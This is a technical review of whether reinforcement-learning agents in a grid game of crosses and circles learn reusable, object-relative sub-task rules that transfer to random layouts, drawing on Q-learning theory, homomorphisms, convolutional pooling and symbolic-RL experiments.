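# Whether reinforcement learners acquire reusable sub-task behaviour that holds when objects are placed at random

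## The question and the terms it needs

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. In *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan (2016) built a small game in which an agent moves around a square grid, one cell up, down, left or right at each turn. It gains a point when it touches a cross and loses a point when it touches a circle, and the object it touches disappears. The crosses and circles start in new places every game. The paper also includes easier versions in which the objects always start in the same places.

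Suppose that after many games the agent collects most of the crosses and touches few circles. It may have learned a small reusable rule, such as "move toward the nearby cross", which works wherever a cross appears, or it may have learned behaviour tied much more closely to the boards it trained on. Agents that differ in this way can earn the same score in training and then behave quite differently on a larger board, or on one with an extra wall.

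### Learning from reward

The state is the situation in which the agent has to act. In this game, it consists of the agent's position and the positions of all the remaining objects. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that in this game is 1, −1 or 0. An episode is a complete game, from the first placement of the objects to the end.

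Most methods give less weight to later rewards by multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. The agent then tries to maximise r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. Discounting therefore favours short paths. With γ = 0 the agent would maximise only the reward for its next move, so a cross two cells away would not affect what it does.

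A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the discounted future reward from taking action a in state s. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy needs no further plan, since it can take the action with the highest value in each state. Q-learning is a standard way to obtain them. The agent starts with arbitrary values, often all zero, and after each move from state s to a new state s′ it corrects the value of the action it has just taken:

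Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward it received, η is the learning rate (how far to move toward the new estimate), and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Take a corridor with a single cross at its right-hand end, η = 1 and γ = 0.9. The first time the agent steps onto the cross, the value of "right" in the neighbouring cell rises from 0 to 1. In a later game it steps right into that neighbouring cell from one cell further off, gets no reward, and still updates:

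0 + 1 × (0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0) = 0.9

The value one cell further back becomes 0.81, and the reward's effect spreads backward along the corridor over successive games. The agent must also try actions that currently look poor, or it would never discover better ones, so during training it usually makes some of its moves at random.

In the simplest version, the agent keeps its Q-values in a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. Murphy points out that such a table does not generalise, because experience with one entry affects the others only through the update itself. If the state is the whole board, moving the cross by one cell creates a different state with blank entries, which the agent has to learn from scratch. With a neural network in place of the table, the agent can apply experience from one board to a similar one. It is much harder to establish what the network carries over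 and whether this amounts to a rule about crosses.

### Layouts, objects and built-in assumptions

A layout is the arrangement of objects and walls at the start of an episode. A fixed layout is the same in every episode, random layouts are drawn anew for each episode, and held-out layouts never occur in training. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tests on new instances from the training distribution from tests on a different distribution. A new random placement of the usual eight crosses and eight circles would be a test on the training distribution. A board with twenty crosses, or with walls where training had none, would come from a different distribution.

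Zero-shot transfer is performance in a changed setting without further training. Kirk and colleagues apply this condition strictly and exclude methods that use any data from the test instances. In the collecting game, the usual test is to train the agent on a fixed layout, stop all learning, and then let it play on random layouts.

A quantity is object-relative when it depends on an object's position relative to the agent, and not on where either is on the board. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the Atari game Asterix, in which the player collects objects such as cauldrons. If positions are written as (row, column), a player at (1, 0) with a cauldron at (1, 5) faces the same situation as a player at (3, 4) with a cauldron at (3, 9). Subtracting the player's position from the cauldron's gives (0, 5) in both cases,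 which means the cauldron is five columns to the right in the same row. An agent that receives the four coordinates instead has to learn that both cases call for the same move.

On a board of five by five cells with one cross, the agent and the cross can occupy 25 × 24 = 600 pairs of positions, but there are only 80 different offsets between them. One of these offsets, with the cross one cell to the agent's right, covers 20 of the 600 pairs. A learner that indexes its table by absolute positions has to learn the response to that offset 20 times, while one that indexes by offsets has to learn it only once. With four crosses and four circles, there are about 1.3 billion possible boards, counting the agent's position. The offset table still needs only 80 entries per action for crosses and another 80 for circles, although the agent also needs some way to combine the entries for different objects.

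The idea is old in artificial intelligence. Finney, Gardiol and Oates (2013), in *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well*, credit Philip Agre and David Chapman with introducing "deictic" descriptions, which identify an object by its relation to the agent. An agent that has learned what to do with the-cup-that-I-am-holding does not need to identify it as cup 3 or cup 7. Finney and colleagues also note that a description centred on a few objects leaves out the rest of the scene, which sometimes matters. For example, an agent with a cross five cells to its right should make one move on an open board and a different move if a wall is in the way.

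A sub-policy is the part of a policy that handles one recurring sub-task, such as approaching a rewarded object or getting round an obstacle. In *Towards Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Common Sense* (2018), d'Avila Garcez, Dutra and Alonso argue that sub-tasks are often shorter than the whole task and may recur, so an agent gets more practice at each and should learn them faster.

Agents differ in how much of this their designers supply. A symbolic prior is a built-in description of the scene as typed objects with positions ("cross at row 2, column 4") instead of raw pixels. A common-sense prior is a built-in general assumption about the world. Garnelo and colleagues list several, including that objects persist over time, that objects which look alike behave alike, and that relations between nearby objects matter more than those between distant ones. An end-to-end learner has no built-in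 list of objects, and its network learns actions directly from observations. It still has built-in assumptions, though. The convolutional networks that commonly process images apply the same small filters at every position, which builds in the assumption that a pattern may appear anywhere. "With priors" and "without priors" are therefore rough labels for agents with more or less built in.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

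Writers who say that an agent has "learned to collect objects" may mean any of three things:

(a) The agent scores well on random layouts.

(b) The agent's choices depend on the object's relative position, wherever on the board the pair stands.

(c) The agent uses the same learned part at different places, and in combination with other sub-tasks.

An agent can satisfy (a) without (b). If every game starts in the middle of the board, the agent may respond properly to crosses there, where it has had the most practice, and haphazardly to those near the edges. It will still score well as long as most of its points come from the middle. An agent can also satisfy (b) without (a). If it heads straight for the nearest cross, through any circles on the way, its choices are object-relative, but its score can be very low.

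The gap between (b) and (c) is harder to see, because (b) concerns behaviour and (c) concerns what produces it. A network might use one set of connections for crosses on the left half of the board and another for crosses on the right. If both sets learned the same response, nobody watching the agent play would notice. Further training would reveal the difference. If crosses on the left now lost the agent a point, an agent with a single shared part should begin to avoid crosses on the right as well, at least at first. The second half of (c), combination, is a separate requirement, because an agent that approaches a lone cross correctly from every cell may still go wrong when a circle is beside it. Kirk and colleagues use the word systematicity for generalisation by recombining known parts and rules. Their example is an agent that has mastered the basics of stacking blocks and can then build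 new configurations.

D'Avila Garcez and colleagues infer (c) from (a) when they argue from play on random layouts that their agent "must have learned sub-tasks independently of where the objects were located", for example to move up if a positive object is above. Their agent receives each object's position as an offset from its own, and it uses the same table entry wherever on the board that offset occurs. This design is a good reason to believe that the agent reuses behaviour across places, and a better reason than its score. It gives less support to the rule as they phrase it, because the agent must learn separate entries for a cross one cell above and a cross three cells above. "Move up if a positive object is above" is therefore a summary of several learned responses.

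Which claims are open therefore depends on the agent. Derstroff and colleagues observe that a policy that receives only relative positions must give the same action probabilities when everything in the scene shifts by the same amount. For such an agent, (b) follows largely from the input, and the interesting open questions are what it scores and how well it combines sub-tasks. For an end-to-end learner, all three claims are open, and any object-relative behaviour has to come from training.

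### Other ways to a good score

The simplest alternative to a reusable rule is a memorised route. On a fixed layout, the agent can learn a sequence of moves that passes through crosses and misses circles without responding to the objects. Random placement removes most of the benefit of memorising a route, but not in every version of the game. An agent that sweeps the board row by row will, given enough time, collect every cross wherever it is placed. This works if the board holds only crosses, but with equal numbers of crosses and circles the same sweep earns a total reward of zero.

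A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right action in training but that the task does not depend on. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) with a toy set of images in which stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. A classifier could separate the two by shape, number of white pixels or location, and testing it on more images with the same regularities cannot show which rule it uses. Reinforcement learners face the same ambiguity. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes how an agent playing the video game Pong can use the height of the opponent's paddle as a stand-in for the position of the ball.

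In the collecting game, a shortcut could come from the program that places the objects. If it tends to cluster the crosses and scatter the circles, an agent could do well by heading for crowded regions with little regard to shape, and it would still do well on held-out layouts from the same program. Some shortcuts are even compatible with (b). An agent that tells crosses from circles by their size may approach the right objects from every cell but fail when the circles are made bigger.

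The remaining alternative is that the agent learns many whole boards separately. With a few hundred training layouts, a large network may be able to learn a good response to each. With billions of possible boards, it cannot see them all, but it can respond similarly to boards that look alike and so build up a set of responses that covers the common cases. Garnelo and colleagues suggest something similar when they conjecture that a deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network that reads the screen) has to form "a statistical picture of all possible object placements". There is no sharp boundary between such a set of responses and a rule. As each response covers more boards and the responses agree with one another more often, the agent's behaviour comes closer to (b).

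Geirhos and colleagues recommend not crediting a network with a high-level ability when shortcut learning adequately explains its behaviour. That is a sensible default for high scores, but low scores also need care, because an agent may have a good rule for approaching crosses and still lose points because it fails to recognise a cross in a new colour.

To assess these claims, the report first covers theory, experiments on the collecting game, and measures that distinguish a rule from the alternatives. It then covers agents that train on many layouts or store skills for reuse. Further evidence comes from tests that deliberately change the scene, the internal activity of trained networks, and robot and language-model agents built on large pretrained models.

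## What theory says about learning and reusing object-relative rules

Adding one circle to the open five-by-five board with a single cross raises the number of placements from 600 to 25 × 24 × 23 = 13,800. An agent with one offset table for crosses and another for circles needs only 160 entries per action, while one that treats every board as a separate state needs 13,800 entries per action, plus about 1,200 for the boards that remain after it collects one of the objects.

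A board with n cells per side has (2n − 1)² − 1 offsets, roughly four times the number of cells. The number of placements grows much faster because each added object multiplies it.

| Board | Objects | Placements | Entries per action in two offset tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 1 cross, 1 circle | 13,800 | 160 |
| 10 × 10 | 1 cross, 1 circle | 970,200 | 720 |
| 5 × 5 | 4 crosses, 4 circles | about 1.3 billion | 160 |
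| 10 × 10 | 4 crosses, 4 circles | about 1.2 million billion | 720 |

This saving rests on two assumptions. The first is that nothing important changes when the whole scene shifts, which alone reduces the 13,800 placements to 3,480 distinct arrangements of agent, cross and circle. The second is that the agent can consider the cross and the circle separately and then combine the answers, for instance by adding their Q-values. This accounts for the remaining drop to 160.

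### When an offset rule loses nothing

Ravindran and Barto (2003), in *SMDP Homomorphisms*, give exact conditions under which an agent can merge states without loss. A homomorphism is a map from one decision problem to a smaller one that discards distinctions between states but preserves the effects of actions. It consists of a function f, which takes each state s to a state f(s) of the small problem, and for each s a function g_s, which translates the actions available there. Write R for expected reward and P for the probability of the next state, with a prime for the small problem. For every state s, action a and next state s′, the map must satisfy:

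R′(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s, a)

P′(f(s′) | f(s), g_s(a)) = the sum of P(s″ | s, a) over all states s″ that f merges with s′

Matching actions in merged states must give the same expected reward and lead to the same merged states with the same probabilities. When both conditions hold, the agent can solve the smaller, merged problem and translate the solution back into an optimal policy for the original one.

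Translating actions lets matching actions have different names. In Ravindran and Barto's example, a grid is symmetric about its diagonal, and moving east from one cell corresponds to moving north from its mirror image. Shifting a scene requires no renaming, because "right" means the same thing everywhere. With renaming, an agent could also treat mirror images and quarter turns of a scene as equivalent, which would cut the 80 offsets to 14.

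Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much such merging lowers a known upper bound on the number of episodes in which a learner's policy falls more than a set amount short of the best. The bound grows with the number of state-action pairs and with the number of states that can follow any one action. Exploiting a symmetry divides the bound by the sizes of the classes of states, actions and successor states that the symmetry merges. The result does not quite cover offsets on an ordinary board, because it requires each symmetry to map the whole board onto itself. Rotations and reflections of a square board do this, but a shift pushes some cells off the edge.

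Edges break the homomorphism too. Suppose that a move into the edge leaves the agent where it is, and that a cross lies two cells above the agent. In the middle of the board, "right" changes the offset to the cross, but in the last column it changes nothing, so two merged states have different successors. With a single cross, the best moves are still the same in both places, because a shortest path never has to leave the rectangle that has the agent and the cross at opposite corners. The exact conditions for a homomorphism are therefore stricter than the agent needs. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) contains a general result of this kind about perfectly realizable abstractions. Roughly, an abstraction is perfectly realizable if the agent can carry out the simplified plan in the original problem without loss. This is true of every abstraction that comes from a homomorphism, and of some that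 do not.

Edges begin to matter when there is also a circle. If the agent, the circle and the cross are next to one another in a row, in that order, the agent should go round the circle. It has to pass below the circle on the top row and above it on the bottom row. The offsets are the same in both cases, so no rule that assigns one move to each set of offsets can be right in both. A rule that always passes above, for example, would leave the agent pushing at the edge forever on the top row. Walls inside the board cause the same problem in more places. A designer can add the offsets of nearby walls and edges to the description, but this requires more entries.

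The assumption that objects are separable fails more often. A table for crosses alone treats boards where a circle blocks the way the same as boards where the way is clear, even though moving right earns −1 on some of them and 0 on others. Crosses also interact with one another. Suppose a wide board has one cross two cells to the agent's left and three crosses three, four and five cells to its right. With γ = 0.9, going left first earns a discounted total of 2.34, while going right first earns 2.51. The rule "move toward the nearest cross" is therefore not the best policy here, although it is object-relative and reusable.

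Garnelo and colleagues' agent records relative positions only for objects within a maximum distance of each other. This makes training much faster, though they acknowledge that the agent can settle on a policy that is good locally but worse than the best overall. D'Avila Garcez and colleagues describe a similar loss when a scene is split into pairs of objects. The split turns one fully observed problem into several partially observed ones, and the agent is no longer guaranteed to find an optimal policy, although it may still find optimal policies for the sub-tasks.

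Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, use a five-state example to show how merging states can go wrong. From the start, action a leads to one state and action b to another, and the designer merges these two. If the agent takes action a from the merged state, it ends up in one of two states and earns 0 or 1, depending on its previous move. The current state and action are no longer enough to predict what comes next, so the merged state lacks the Markov property, which ordinary Q-learning relies on. An agent with a short range of view has the same difficulty when a cross passes out of range, because the board then looks the same as if the cross had never been there.

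### Relative descriptions and options

Agre and Chapman used deictic descriptions in Pengi (1987), a program that played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. They wrote its rules by hand, using descriptions such as "the bee on the other side of this block", and the program did not learn. In *Learning with Deictic Representation*, Finney, Gardiol and colleagues (2004) explain that such descriptions appealed to reinforcement learning researchers because the usual lists of facts about the world are often intractably large and generalise poorly. Their other paper on the subject, *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well*, takes its title from their disappointing experiments, in which agents with deictic descriptions learned less well than agents with the full list in a simple world of stackable blocks.

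In relational reinforcement learning, Sašo Džeroski, Luc De Raedt and Kurt Driessens (2001) described states by logical facts, such as "block a is on block b", and had the agent learn a tree of logical tests that predicts Q-values. The tests can contain variables, so a test for "some block with nothing on top of it" applies to any block. The agent can therefore apply what it has learned to blocks it has never handled.

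In the object-oriented decision processes of Carlos Diuk, Andre Cohen and Michael Littman (2008), the agent instead learns what its actions do. It might learn, for example, that moving north has no effect when a wall is directly to the north, and then apply this to every wall. The agent reuses this knowledge, but still has to plan its behaviour from it. In both approaches, the designer supplies the objects and the vocabulary of relations.

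The theory above leaves open where a sub-task begins and ends. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) define these limits with options, which are courses of action that can last for many steps. An option has three parts: an initiation set, the states where it may start; a policy to follow while it runs; and a termination condition, the probability of stopping in each state. Their option for opening a door is available only where there is a door, has a policy for reaching, grasping and turning the knob, and ends when the door is open. In the collecting game, an option for approaching a cross could start whenever a cross is in range, move the agent closer, and stop when it touches the cross or when a circle blocks the way. A higher-level policy then chooses among options much as an ordinary policy chooses among actions.

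An option's policy could be defined over absolute cells rather than relative to objects, in which case an "approach the cross" option would work for only one cross in one place. Ravindran and Barto remove this restriction by combining options with homomorphisms. In their example, an agent has to collect an object from each of five similar rooms and then reach a central corridor. They call the homomorphism conditions "very strict", and the task as a whole has no useful reduction that meets them, but the sub-task "get the object and leave the room" has the same structure in every room. The full description includes the room, the agent's coordinates and five yes-or-no entries for the objects held, which allows up to 38,400 combinations. The shared sub-task needs only a position within a room and one yes-or-no entry, or 200 combinations. Ravindran and Barto call the resulting option, which the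 agent can use in all five rooms, a relativized option.

This is close to what claim (c) requires, which is a single learned part that works in many places. However, the designer supplies the correspondence between rooms, and the agent learns only the behaviour. *Deictic Option Schemas* (Ravindran, Barto and Mathew, 2007) presents a Bayesian algorithm with which the agent also learns the right representation for a given sub-problem, and tests it in a complex game. *Approximate Homomorphisms* (Ravindran and Barto, 2004) extends the theory to problems that do not satisfy the conditions exactly.

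### What rewards can and cannot determine

If nobody has built in an offset rule, whether rewards alone could lead an agent to one depends on the layouts it trains on. Suppose the board contains a single cross, always in the top right-hand corner. The rule "go right to the last column, then up" uses only the agent's own position, and the rule "move toward the cross, sideways first" uses only the offset. Both give the same move in every cell, so they earn the same reward however long training lasts. While the cross stays put, the agent's position and the offset determine each other, so every rule that uses only one of them has an exact equivalent that uses only the other.

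The outcome therefore depends on the learner's bias, meaning whatever in its design or training leads it to one rule when several fit equally well. An agent whose table has one entry per cell will keep going to the top right-hand corner after the cross has moved. An agent with an offset table will respond to the cross in its new place, but only from offsets it has already met. With one fixed cross, it can meet at most 24 of the 80 offsets, and if that cross is in the top right-hand corner, it never has a reason to learn "left" or "down". Four crosses, one in each corner, would together provide all 80. Successful transfer from a fixed layout is thus evidence about the agent's design and the particular layout, but only weak evidence about what reward can teach.

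Garnelo and colleagues report that, on a fixed grid of crosses and circles, their deep Q-network soon learned to move down the diagonal, a route that happens to pass through crosses and miss circles. The reward on that layout did not penalize this route.

With random layouts, the same cell has a cross to its left in one game and to its right in another, so an agent that ignores the cross earns less than one that responds to it. An offset rule still earns the same reward as a rule that looks up both absolute positions and gives the same answers. If training covers every placement, the two rules differ only in how the agent stores them, but if it covers only some, they can agree on those and give different answers on the rest.

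How much a finite set of training layouts leaves undetermined depends on the learner's representation. Four crosses and four circles can be arranged on a five-by-five board in about 76 million ways, so 200 layouts cover roughly one in 380,000, which is a tiny training set for a learner that has to treat each board separately. The same 200 layouts contain 800 crosses, enough for a learner that uses an offset table to practise each of the 80 offsets many times.

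Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that a limited set of training situations also changes which policy is best. They imagine a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows one by one, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so ordinary training favours the map. In a new zoo it may misread the map, so looking through the windows could be the better choice.

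The map gives the robot all the information it needs, so the problem is fully observed in the usual sense, but the robot can't be certain how to interpret a new map. Ghosh and colleagues treat this uncertainty as a hidden part of the state. In their "epistemic POMDP" (a partially observed decision problem), each episode begins by drawing one environment from all those consistent with the training data, and the agent is not told which one it is in. If the assumed probabilities are right, a policy's expected score in this problem equals its expected score at test time. Policies that are optimal in training can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy for this problem.

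There is an exception when a single policy is optimal in every environment consistent with the data, because the agent then does not need to know which one it is in. In the collecting game, with one cross on an open board, a rule for approaching the cross is such a policy as long as crosses keep their meaning and the agent can recognise them. Ordinary training may still not find that rule, because memorised routes may earn just as much reward on the training layouts. The exception also does not extend to policies that are optimal in many, but not all, of the possible environments, which Ghosh and colleagues prove can generalise poorly.

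Built-in offsets would not remove every difficulty either. In one of their experiments, an agent guesses the category of a clothing image and loses a point for each wrong guess until it gets the answer right. When a trained deep Q-network guessed wrong on a new image, it repeated the same guess, although trying the other categories would have scored better. Similarly, an agent that meets an unfamiliar shape in the collecting game might do best to touch one and remember the result, but a fixed rule from offsets to moves does not allow this.

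They found similar evidence in richer games. Procgen is a suite of 16 video games with levels generated by a program. When a standard agent trained on only 50 levels of the maze game, its score on new levels fell during training to below that of the random policy it had started with. An ensemble of four policies, trained on overlapping samples of the levels with a penalty for disagreeing, avoided the decline. Such a penalty discourages behaviour that suits only a few layouts, but it does not require the shared behaviour to be object-relative.

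### Whether a pixel learner has to learn every placement

Garnelo and colleagues conjecture that a deep Q-network needs a statistical picture of all possible placements. This is true of a lookup table over whole boards, which has to learn each placement separately. But a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so it has to learn the weights of a cross-detecting filter only once. It records each filter's responses in a grid of numbers called a feature map. When a cross moves, the response moves with it, a property called equivariance.

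The next layers of the network determine how much of this sharing is kept. Many networks for reinforcement learning, including the usual deep Q-network, flatten the feature maps into one long list of numbers. A dense layer then gives each number its own weight to every unit. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) examines a widely used 15-layer network of this type, Impala-CNN. For an image of 64 by 64 pixels, its convolutional layers produce 32 final feature maps of 8 by 8 positions, and the dense layer connects these 2,048 numbers to 256 units. This takes more than half a million weights, 84% of the network's total. The network recognises a cross with the same filters everywhere, but it responds to the cross with different weights at each of the 64 positions, so practice with crosses at the top left does little to train the weights for crosses at the bottom right.

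Even so, the conjecture overstates what a flattened network needs. Number the columns from left to right and the rows from bottom to top. Let the score for "right" be the cross's column minus the agent's, let the score for "up" be the cross's row minus the agent's, and give "left" and "down" the opposite scores. On an open five-by-five board with one cross, an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action reaches the cross from all 600 placements. Each score is the sum of one number for the cross's absolute position and one for the agent's, which a dense layer can easily represent. The learner would have to see the cross and the agent in enough different cells, but not in every combination. With two crosses, simple addition fails because it sends the agent towards a point between them, and the network needs further layers to choose which cross to pursue. A flattened network can therefore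 represent a compact solution, but its design doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

Trumpp and colleagues tested global average pooling as an alternative to flattening. It replaces each feature map with its average, so the dense layer receives information about whether a pattern is present but not where. The average still preserves the relation between two objects, while dropping their absolute position, if a filter in a late layer covers a large enough area to respond to a combination such as "cross two cells to the right of the agent". If the agent and the cross are too far apart for any filter to cover both, the average loses the relation as well.

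Across Procgen, the largest pooled network in *Impoola* scored 17% higher than Impala-CNN on the full range of levels, with 35% fewer parameters. The biggest gains came in games whose view is not already centred on the agent. In one of those games, Bigfish, *Impoola* also measured how far the action probabilities changed when the agent and the other characters were shifted together against a still background. They changed a great deal in the flattened network and much less in the pooled one. This is a fairly direct test of claim (b). It is less certain that reduced sensitivity to position caused the higher scores, since pooling also removes most of the dense layer's weights. *Impoola* suggests only that this reduced sensitivity may be central.

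*Eigenspace Restructuring* (2021), a theoretical paper from outside reinforcement learning, proves for a simplified class of networks that pooling after convolution reduces the data needed by a factor equal to the size of the pooling window. With unlimited data, pooling doesn't make training more efficient. If these results carry over to reinforcement learning, pooling should help most when there are few training layouts.

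Even with pooling, a network's output can depend partly on position. Networks usually pad the image borders with zeros, and filters can use this padding to detect position. Many networks also skip positions between layers, so a one-pixel shift can change their responses in a way that a larger shift does not.

Which states a network can treat alike also depends on what it learns to output. A cross one cell to the right and a cross three cells to the right have the same best move, but with γ = 0.9 that move's Q-values are 1 and 0.81. A network that outputs only moves can treat the two states alike, but one that outputs Q-values must distinguish them. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) draws this distinction between states that share a best action and states that a homomorphism would merge, and finds that the invariances a network learns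 depend on its learning objective.

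## Experiments on a collecting game with object positions built in

If an agent receives the objects as a list of types and positions, how a network's weights treat different parts of the image no longer matters. The remaining question is how well a simple learner can do with such a list. Garnelo and colleagues built such an agent for their grid of crosses and circles and called the approach deep symbolic reinforcement learning (Deep Symbolic RL). D'Avila Garcez and colleagues then changed two steps of the method and reported much better results on random layouts.

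### How Deep Symbolic RL turns images into offsets

Deep Symbolic RL extracts its own list of objects from images. It uses a small convolutional autoencoder, which needs no labels because it learns by compressing images and reconstructing them. Garnelo and colleagues trained it on 5,000 randomly generated images with varying numbers of objects. For each pixel, the program finds the filter with the strongest response and keeps the pixel only if that response exceeds a threshold. Ideally, this leaves one pixel per object.

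The program then compares the responses of all the filters at that pixel with those of the types it has found so far. If one matches closely enough, the program assigns the object that type, and otherwise it creates a new one. The designers don't specify in advance that the game contains crosses and circles. The method works partly because the images contain only three shapes on a plain background and the designers chose the thresholds by hand.

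Next, the program has to work out which object in one image corresponds to which object in the next. It scores each possible match by

L = w₁ / (1 + d) + w₂T + w₃ / (1 + ΔN)

Here d is the distance between the two positions, T is the learned probability that an object of the first type turns into one of the second, and ΔN is the difference in their numbers of neighbours. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are again set by hand. An extra type, "non-existent", covers objects that appear or vanish, so a cross that the agent collects changes from "cross" to "non-existent". This builds the assumption that objects persist into the system.

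The program now replaces absolute positions with relative ones for pairs of objects within a maximum distance of each other, and records how the relative positions change from one image to the next. For example, it might record that a cross was two cells to the agent's right and is now one cell to its right.

The agent learns from these entries by ordinary Q-learning, with a separate table for each pair of types. One table covers the agent and crosses, another the agent and circles, and the agent updates each as if its pair were the whole game. To choose a move, the agent looks up the entries for every object in range, adds them for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. During training, it makes 10% of its moves at random. The entries in the sum show why the agent chose a move, which is much harder to find out with a deep network.

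### Results on fixed and random boards

Garnelo and colleagues trained 20 agents separately, in epochs of 100 moves, for up to 1,000 epochs. Every ten epochs, they tested each agent on ten games of 200 moves. They reported the average score and also the percentage of collected objects that were crosses, because agents with the same score can differ greatly in how well they tell crosses from circles. About 50% of the objects collected by an agent that ignores shape will be crosses.

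| Trained on | Tested on | Deep Symbolic RL | Deep Q-network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed layout | Fixed layout | about 70% | 100% |
| Random layouts | Random layouts | about 70% | about 50% |
| Fixed layout | Random layouts | about 70% | about 50% |

The deep Q-network's perfect share on the fixed layout came from its diagonal route, which was useless once the objects moved. The symbolic agent did about equally well in all three conditions, though slightly worse on random boards after training on the fixed one. Since its share hardly depended on the layout, the agent's design probably kept it at 70%. One known weakness is its limited range of view, which can leave it stuck in a spot surrounded by circles. This lowers its score but doesn't explain why 30% of the objects it collected were circles.

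The deep Q-network scored 50% on random boards after only 100,000 moves (1,000 epochs of 100), so this result is weaker evidence than it looks. Garnelo and colleagues thought the network might eventually learn the random game with longer training on it, but never from the fixed layout alone. *Injecting Prior Knowledge for Transfer Learning into Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Badreddine and Spranger, 2019) supports the first claim. It used a similar game on a five-by-five board, with new positions and numbers of objects in every game. A more recent type of deep Q-network trained for 10 million moves in each version of the game, and it relearned the task from images alone every time the version changed. The symbolic agent's clear advantage in the 2016 experiment is therefore speed, as it had an effective policy after about 200 epochs, or about 250 counting the images used to train the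 autoencoder.

### Giving credit to the right object

D'Avila Garcez and colleagues built a simpler version of the system, called Symbolic Reinforcement Learning (SRL). It receives the types and positions of objects directly, with no image processing, and keeps only the pairs that include the agent. They identified one problem in how the agent learns from rewards and another in how it combines its tables.

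SRL can learn wrong values because it uses every reward to update the entries for all the objects on the board. Suppose there is a cross one cell to the agent's right and a circle three cells to its right. The agent steps right, collects the cross and earns 1. SRL also updates the circle table, in the entry for moving right when a circle is three cells to the right. With the learning rate of 1 and the discount factor of 0.9 that d'Avila Garcez and colleagues used, the new value is 1 plus 0.9 times the best value for a circle two cells away. If that best value is still 0, the entry becomes 1, which favours moving towards the circle. The correct value is 0, because an agent that meets a lone circle can avoid it. A learning rate of 1 makes the error worse, since each update completely replaces the old value, and on a fixed layout the same coincidence can recur in game after game.

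The improved agent, Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Common Sense (SRL+CS), changes this step. When the reward is not zero, it updates only the entry for the object it has just touched, whose offset is now (0, 0). When the reward is zero, it updates the entries for all the objects as before, so values can still spread from near offsets to distant ones. This builds in the assumption that rewards come from contact, which is true of the collecting game but not of every game.

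With correct credit on an open board, the value of each move in the cross table settles at 0.9 to the power k, where k is the number of moves the agent then needs to reach the cross. In the circle table, the value settles at −1 for the move that touches the circle and 0 for every other move.

### Why separately learned Q-values do not add up

Even with perfect tables, adding the values can lead to the wrong move. Suppose the agent is at (0, 0) on a large open board, where the first number counts columns to the right and the second counts rows up. There are crosses at (2, 0), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The table compares the summed values for the first move with the most reward the agent can earn after heading for that side.

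| First move | Value from (2, 0) | Value from each cross on the left | Sum | Discounted reward actually available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0.5905 | 2.081 | 1.77 |
| Left | 0.729 | 0.729 | 2.187 | 1.63 |

Going right is better, although the sum favours going left. An agent that goes right collects crosses on moves 2, 8 and 10, which are worth 0.9 + 0.478 + 0.387 = 1.765. If it goes left, it collects them on moves 4, 6 and 12, worth 0.729 + 0.590 + 0.314 = 1.633.

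Both sums are too high because each entry is calculated as if the agent will use all its later moves to reach that one cross. After a step to the left, for example, the cross on the right still contributes 0.729, as if the agent would turn round and fetch it next, although it will fetch the other two first. The overestimate is 0.55 for left and 0.32 for right, which is enough to reverse the order.

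Russell and Zimdars (2003) studied this design in general in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Several subagents each learn Q-values for their own reward function, and a central arbitrator picks the action with the highest sum. The agent as a whole reaches an optimal policy if the subagents use a method called Sarsa, but behaves suboptimally if they use Q-learning. Sarsa updates each Q-value using the value of the action the agent actually takes next, whereas Q-learning uses the value of the best next action. With Sarsa, each subagent's values therefore predict the reward it will get from the agent's actual behaviour, including delays while the agent serves the other subagents, so the sum of these values predicts the agent's total reward.

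In the example, the correct contributions for going right are the 0.9, 0.478 and 0.387 above. But 0.478 is correct for the cross at (−3, 1) only because the agent fetches another cross first. If that cross were the only one on the board, the same move would be worth 0.59. A table indexed by offset can store only one of these values for that offset. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this kind of decomposition reaches the optimum when every learner receives the full state, and point out that this is not guaranteed when each receives only its own part. The exact solution therefore loses much of the saving that offset tables offer.

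Adding separately learned values can also stop the agent from collecting anything. Laroche and colleagues describe an agent with a wall directly below it and a piece of fruit two cells away in each of the other three directions. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving toward any fruit has a summed value of 2.36, because it brings the agent closer to one and takes it further from the other two. Pushing against the wall has a value of 2.43, so the agent does that forever. They call this situation an attractor.

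The same can happen without a wall. On an open board with one cross two cells from the agent in each of the four directions, all four first moves are equally good. If the agent steps up, collecting the adjacent cross is worth 1 + 3 × 0.656 = 2.97, but stepping back to the centre is worth 4 × 0.81 = 3.24. The agent therefore steps back, and continues like this until the game ends.

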